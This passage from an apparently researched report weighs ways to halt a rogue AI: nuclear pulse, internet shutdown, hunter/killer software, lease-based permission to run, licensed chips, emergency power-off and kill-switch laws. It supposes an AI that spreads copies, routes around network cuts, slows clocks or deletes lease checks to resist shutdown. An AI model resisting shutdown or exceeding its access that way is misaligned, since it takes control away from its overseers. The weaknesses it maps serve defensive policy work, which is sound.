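A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines far below. Vermeer argues that using one against an AI would make sense only under four conditions. The pulse would have to damage the equipment enough, and the United States would need enough weapons. The attack would have to weaken the AI more than it weakened people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would also have to hold their fire, even though the launch would look to them like the start of a nuclear war.

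The first condition is very uncertain. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and those used for large computing sites may weaken it considerably. Only setting off a real pulse would show how much damage it would do.

The number of weapons is a problem too. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometers of land would take:

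**150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions**

The pulse might damage the electricity grid more reliably than the computers. That could eventually deprive the AI of power, but data centers have batteries and generators, while many homes and businesses have no backup power. People might lose electricity before the AI did, along with the communications they needed to respond. Vermeer notes that if the authorities knew which sites to target, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be a better choice.

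#### A global internet shutdown

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to prevent copies from spreading further and working together. It would not stop any copy from running. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that routes traffic, disabling the internet's address directory (DNS), and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.

| Target | What the United States would need | Why it might not work |
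|---|---|---|
| Routing | Control of nearly all the largest network companies at the same moment, most of them probably based abroad | A capable AI might find routes through smaller and private networks |
| The address directory | Control of the 12 organizations that run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States | Other servers keep copies that would last about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly |
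| Physical connections | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and almost unanimous international agreement | Private cables, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

Vermeer thinks the directory might be the easiest of these targets, but points out that it exists mainly because people remember names more easily than numbers. An AI could manage without the names.

Redundancy makes all of these approaches harder. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Engineers built in alternative routes so that a broken cable would not isolate a country, and traffic can take the same routes if a government cuts the cable on purpose.

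The internet is the best example of F2, because it has no control plane through which one order could stop everything. About 200,000 separately managed networks make their own decisions about traffic, so stopping all of it would require the cooperation of a great many people.

A successful shutdown of the internet would do enormous damage, because finance, public safety, traffic control, the military and the control systems of power and water companies all depend on it to some degree. People would also have to track down the remaining copies of the AI system without it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to exchange information before they could tell that they were investigating the same incident, and investigators in dozens of countries would find it much harder to do so with the internet down.

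#### Specialized AI

The last option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds of narrow AI tool for this, both with little or no ability to set their own goals. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" programs would spread in the same way but try to find the rogue AI and remove it.

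In principle, these tools could be far more precise than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown, but they are still speculative and might not work against a sophisticated opponent. Digital vermin would also take computing power from everyone else using the machines they entered, including hospitals and the people fighting the AI.

Either tool would need to spread widely and survive attempts to remove it, which are two of the properties that make a rogue AI hard to stop. Vermeer lists losing control of the tools among the risks. If that happened, people would have to find the copies of a tool they had built as well as the copies of the rogue AI.

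## Designs that tolerate faults and still stop on command

RAND's three last resorts would act from outside on machines whose builders had not included a way to stop them. Builders could include one from the start without making the system much less reliable. A system can keep running when its parts break and still stop when its permission to run ends. But a machine that has lost contact with its operators can't determine whether they want it to stop or the network has failed.

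### When a fault should stop the machine

A *fail-safe* system stops, or moves to some other safe state, when something goes wrong. A train's dead-man control is fail-safe because the driver has to keep pressing a pedal or handle, and the train brakes if the driver collapses and releases it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper on stopping AI agents from outside, compares an AI kill switch with dead-man controls and with the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. In each case, the ability to stop the process lies in the equipment around it rather than in the process itself.

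A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault. A modern airliner, for example, has several flight-control computers. It cannot safely stop in the air, so the pilots must be able to steer even if one computer fails.

Some machines must be shut down in a certain order to stop safely. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt risky technologies, Perez (2026) points out that an abrupt shutdown at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

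Stopping a GPU rarely endangers anyone nearby. Companies make data centers fail-operational mostly because idle machines are expensive and customers pay for services that stay available. Some customers, such as hospitals, also depend on those services for safety. So batteries take over when the grid fails, Kubernetes replaces failed copies of a program, and AWS's virtual machines keep running when the control plane goes down.

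A system can tolerate faults and still stop on command. A train with two engines can lose one and keep going, but it still brakes if the driver lets go of the pedal. Similarly, a training run could continue after losing a GPU but stop after losing its permission to run.

### Permission that expires

Distributed computing has had a tool for this since 1989, when *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton) proposed a way to keep copies of shared files consistent. A *lease* gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. For example, a workstation might keep a copy of a file and hold a ten-second lease on it. During those ten seconds, the central server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows changes, without needing to find out what happened.

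An operator could use the same kind of lease to give an AI program permission to run. The program would renew its lease regularly, and the software on its server would stop it if the lease ran out, even if nobody could reach that server.

This could also make a system more reliable. If each lease were shorter than the five minutes that Kubernetes waits before replacing copies on an unreachable server, the originals would stop before their replacements started.

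The length of the lease involves a trade-off. Let L be the length of the lease and r the time between renewals, each of which resets the lease to its full length. If the operator withdraws permission just after a renewal, the program runs for another L. If an outage begins just before a renewal is due, the lease has L − r left. So, provided that the program keeps trying to renew:

**longest wait for a halt = L**

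**outage the program always survives = L − r**

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest wait for a halt | Outage it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 55 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

If the renewal service had been down throughout AWS's 14-and-a-half-hour outage in October 2025, programs with 24-hour leases renewed every hour would have kept running, while those with one-hour leases would all have stopped within an hour, even if no one wanted them to.

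More frequent renewal helps only a little. A program cannot detect why renewals have stopped, so the longest outage it is sure to survive is always shorter than the longest wait for a halt.

Operators can reduce the trade-off in two ways. They can send an ordinary stop order, which takes seconds when the network works, and rely on the lease only when the order doesn't get through. They can also run several renewal servers on separate networks. That makes false stops rarer without lengthening the lease, as long as all the servers act on the same decision to withdraw permission.

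A short lease also matters less when people are slow to notice a problem. If noticing takes ten days, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, replacing a 24-hour lease with a one-hour lease would shorten the episode from at most 11 days to about 10. The shorter lease could be decisive against an attack that staff detect within minutes.

Leases also depend on accurate clocks. Gray and Cheriton warn that a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired. They treat this as a rare fault, but an AI with administrator access might slow the clock on purpose or delete the software that checks the lease. Someone who stole a model could also run it without the check.

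### A license in the chip

Putting the check in the chip would make it harder to remove. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data center chip would contain a security module that blocked it from working unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically.

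CNAS was mainly concerned with export controls. If someone smuggled chips into a country where they were banned, the chips' licenses would eventually expire. The same mechanism could also stop an AI, which is why Axios calls it the "proposed ultimate kill switch".

Many of the components already exist. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses it to check that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a basic version might need only a software update on existing chips. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 can reject altered software and prevent a return to older versions. In Petrie's example, a license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

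Owners might save up licenses to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Ten spare one-week licenses would delay a halt by ten weeks. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licenses only after the chip proves it has used the old ones.

Commercial security features don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore suggests starting with chips designed to show signs of tampering, which inspectors could look for, and then developing chips that resist it. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate protection in 18 months to four years.

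*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a stronger design with thousands of small security blocks spread through each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and stops it when the block's allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

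Here redundancy makes the machine easier to stop, but it also adds parts that could fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly shutting off its circuit, about 1% of chips would fail this way each year. A training run on 16,384 GPUs would lose one about every two days. The Llama 3 run had a fault in a GPU or its memory every 4.8 hours, so these failures would raise that rate by roughly a tenth. Petrie thinks ordinary chip-testing methods can keep the risk low.

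The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a halt by power cut, the chips would therefore do nothing until someone issued new licenses, even if Kubernetes tried to restart a program when the electricity came back. But a server that needed an ordinary restart while the licensing service was down would also stay off, even if it had days of allowance left before the restart.

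It is uncertain how close any of this is to practical use. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated hardware-enabled controls low in readiness, meaning they lacked even functional prototypes. They published this about 18 months after CNAS made its estimate, though that estimate assumed a serious effort by leading chip firms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that engineers had still hardly examined most of the mechanisms in policy proposals. Even after chipmakers add a license check, older chips will stay in use for years.

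Barnett and colleagues gave a high rating to controls on whole data centers, such as switches that shut off the chips. These controls don't need new chips, but someone has to know where the data center is and have access to it.

### Who would hold the keys

A chip license would give somebody the power to stop other people's computing. CNAS leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator should have it. Petrie argues against giving it to manufacturers, because fear of bad publicity might keep a company from refusing a customer a license.

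Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. With three key holders, the number of signatures required for each license would have large effects.

| Signatures required | Refusals that cause a halt | Key holders that can be offline | Keys a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If a chip's license required keys from all three governments, any one of them could stop every licensed chip. If one key were enough, all three would have to refuse in order to halt the chips, which is the coordination problem that makes a worldwide shutdown so hard today. Requiring two of the three keys is a reasonable compromise if the key holders are independent, but two allies could still act against the third.

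The key holders would also need to know which chips to stop. A basic license applies to a chip, whatever program it is running. If an AI rented properly licensed servers under a false name, the chips would keep receiving licenses until investigators found them. Refusing licenses to everybody would avoid the search but also stop all useful work on those chips.

A refusal might only need to slow a chip, not stop it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run at reduced capacity after a license expires. That would hinder a large training run, but a small AI agent might still work on slower chips.

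### Emergency power-off and the grid connection

Many data centers already have a physical switch that stops everything in a room. In the United States, computer rooms that use the special wiring rules in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code must have a way to disconnect the electronic equipment and the room's dedicated cooling. The rule is meant to protect staff and firefighters. It also covers battery supplies in the room, so an emergency power-off can stop equipment that would keep running on batteries if only the grid connection were cut.

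Accidental activation is a familiar problem. People have mistaken the button for a door release, so operators often cover it. Rooms wired under the code's ordinary rules don't need the button, which is partly why some operators prefer those rules.

The switch halts an AI quickly, but it also stops every customer's work in the room, and the control plane may start new copies of the AI elsewhere. Perez adds that a sudden loss of power can corrupt the logs that investigators need.

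Grid connections give governments a slower way to intervene. Large data centers need permission to connect, so a government could require them to disclose what they run, which jobs can safely be stopped, and whether their shutdown procedures work. In an emergency, officials could then tell a training run from a hospital's records system.

Some electricity contracts already allow interruptions. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can require cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A similar rule might slow a big training run considerably. But a site that normally used 100 megawatts would keep 5, enough for a few hundred eight-GPU servers. Its operator would choose which servers stayed on, and a misbehaving AI might need only one of them.

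Rules on grid connections would have little effect on a company that generates its own power on site with gas turbines, unless the rules also covered private power plants. Electricity regulators are also poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, so another agency would have to make that decision.

### Duties to be able to stop, and practice in stopping

Few laws require anyone to be able to halt an AI. Perez examined 40 laws, technical standards and company policies and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop an AI. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system already running. None of the 40 covers servers, chips or power supplies.

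The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority has the power to use the button. South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this power would work well in a real emergency, because no institution is responsible for carrying out the shutdown.

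In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further and require companies to be able to stop an AI system's inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a shutdown order, so the government could sometimes act before deaths or large losses. The company would have to preserve the model, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could appeal, but an appeal would not delay the halt. Defying an order could cost $20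 million a day, about two weeks' revenue for the smallest company the bill covers.

The bill would not require regular tests. The government would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, so the first full test could come during an emergency.

Engineers test failover by breaking parts of a system and checking that the work continues, but this doesn't show whether a company can stop the work everywhere. In a halt drill, staff would time how long the last copy took to stop after the order, then search for copies they had missed, like the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026.

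Such drills need not be very disruptive. Engineers could save a checkpoint before a drill on a training run and lose perhaps an hour. For a public service, a company could hold the drill when it retires an old model, since it would have to remove every copy anyway.

Some company policies contain related commitments. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard from 2022 requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. Developers would probably have to run a test to estimate that time reliably. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting development at a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model, but not for stopping one already in use.

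Perez correctly concludes that none of the main developers' frameworks provides for halting a running model, but OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule does apply to running models.

The legal authority to stop an AI system may be missing more often than the technology. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible in principle but unavailable in practice, which Perez attributed to a lack of legal authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. This result depends partly on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. For systems that acted autonomously, technology was the main gap, in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, too few to say much about AI agents in data centers.

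People also have to use the switch. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and the moving steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Passengers walked by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

### Objections to building a switch

Making a stop switch easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. An unnecessary stop can make people fall on an escalator, and an unnecessary halt of an AI service can leave customers without something they need. With leases, a fault in the renewal service could also stop every machine at once, which is the kind of common-cause failure that the system's engineers have worked hard to remove.

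An attacker could cause the same failure deliberately. Blocking renewals for an hour would stop every machine on a one-hour lease, while a 24-hour lease would give staff most of a day to respond. For chip licenses, Petrie suggests terms of several days and emergency delivery by satellite or on a physical storage device. An attacker who destroyed all copies of the signing keys could disable the chips permanently, so the key holders would need backups in several places.

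Attackers already target shutdown systems. The Triton malware, for instance, attacked the safety controls of industrial equipment and could have prevented a safe shutdown. Perez recommends that machines check who sent a stop order and whether that person has the authority to give it. The AI should have no part in deciding whether the order is valid.

Governments could also abuse the switch. A country that controlled chip licenses could shut down a foreign rival's data centers during a trade dispute, or a newspaper's servers before an election. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to develop the ability to halt AI, acknowledge that this ability would greatly expand government authority.

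Perez would limit that authority by requiring each emergency order to name the activity, give reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. This would prevent officials from keeping a company shut down indefinitely without justification. But if the agency couldn't renew its order, perhaps because the same AI had disrupted its work, the order would expire and the system could start again.

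The hardest objection to answer with better switches is that stopping a service harms the people who depend on it. Switches that stop only part of a system help to some extent. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. A narrow stop suits a single faulty agent, but if the underlying model is dangerous, every agent that uses it has to stop.

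Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to keep minimum services, such as triaging patients or supplying water, running without the AI. He found no existing law that requires this. Preparing for it would cost money every year but would make managers less afraid to order a halt.

Perez also proposes a delay before some harmful actions become final, which would allow more time for a halt. For example, a bank might hold an AI agent's transfers for two hours. If staff noticed a problem and withdrew the agent's permission within 30 minutes of the first suspicious transfer, a one-hour lease would stop the agent at least half an hour before that transfer went through. Someone would still have to cancel the pending transfers, because stopping the agent would not recall them.
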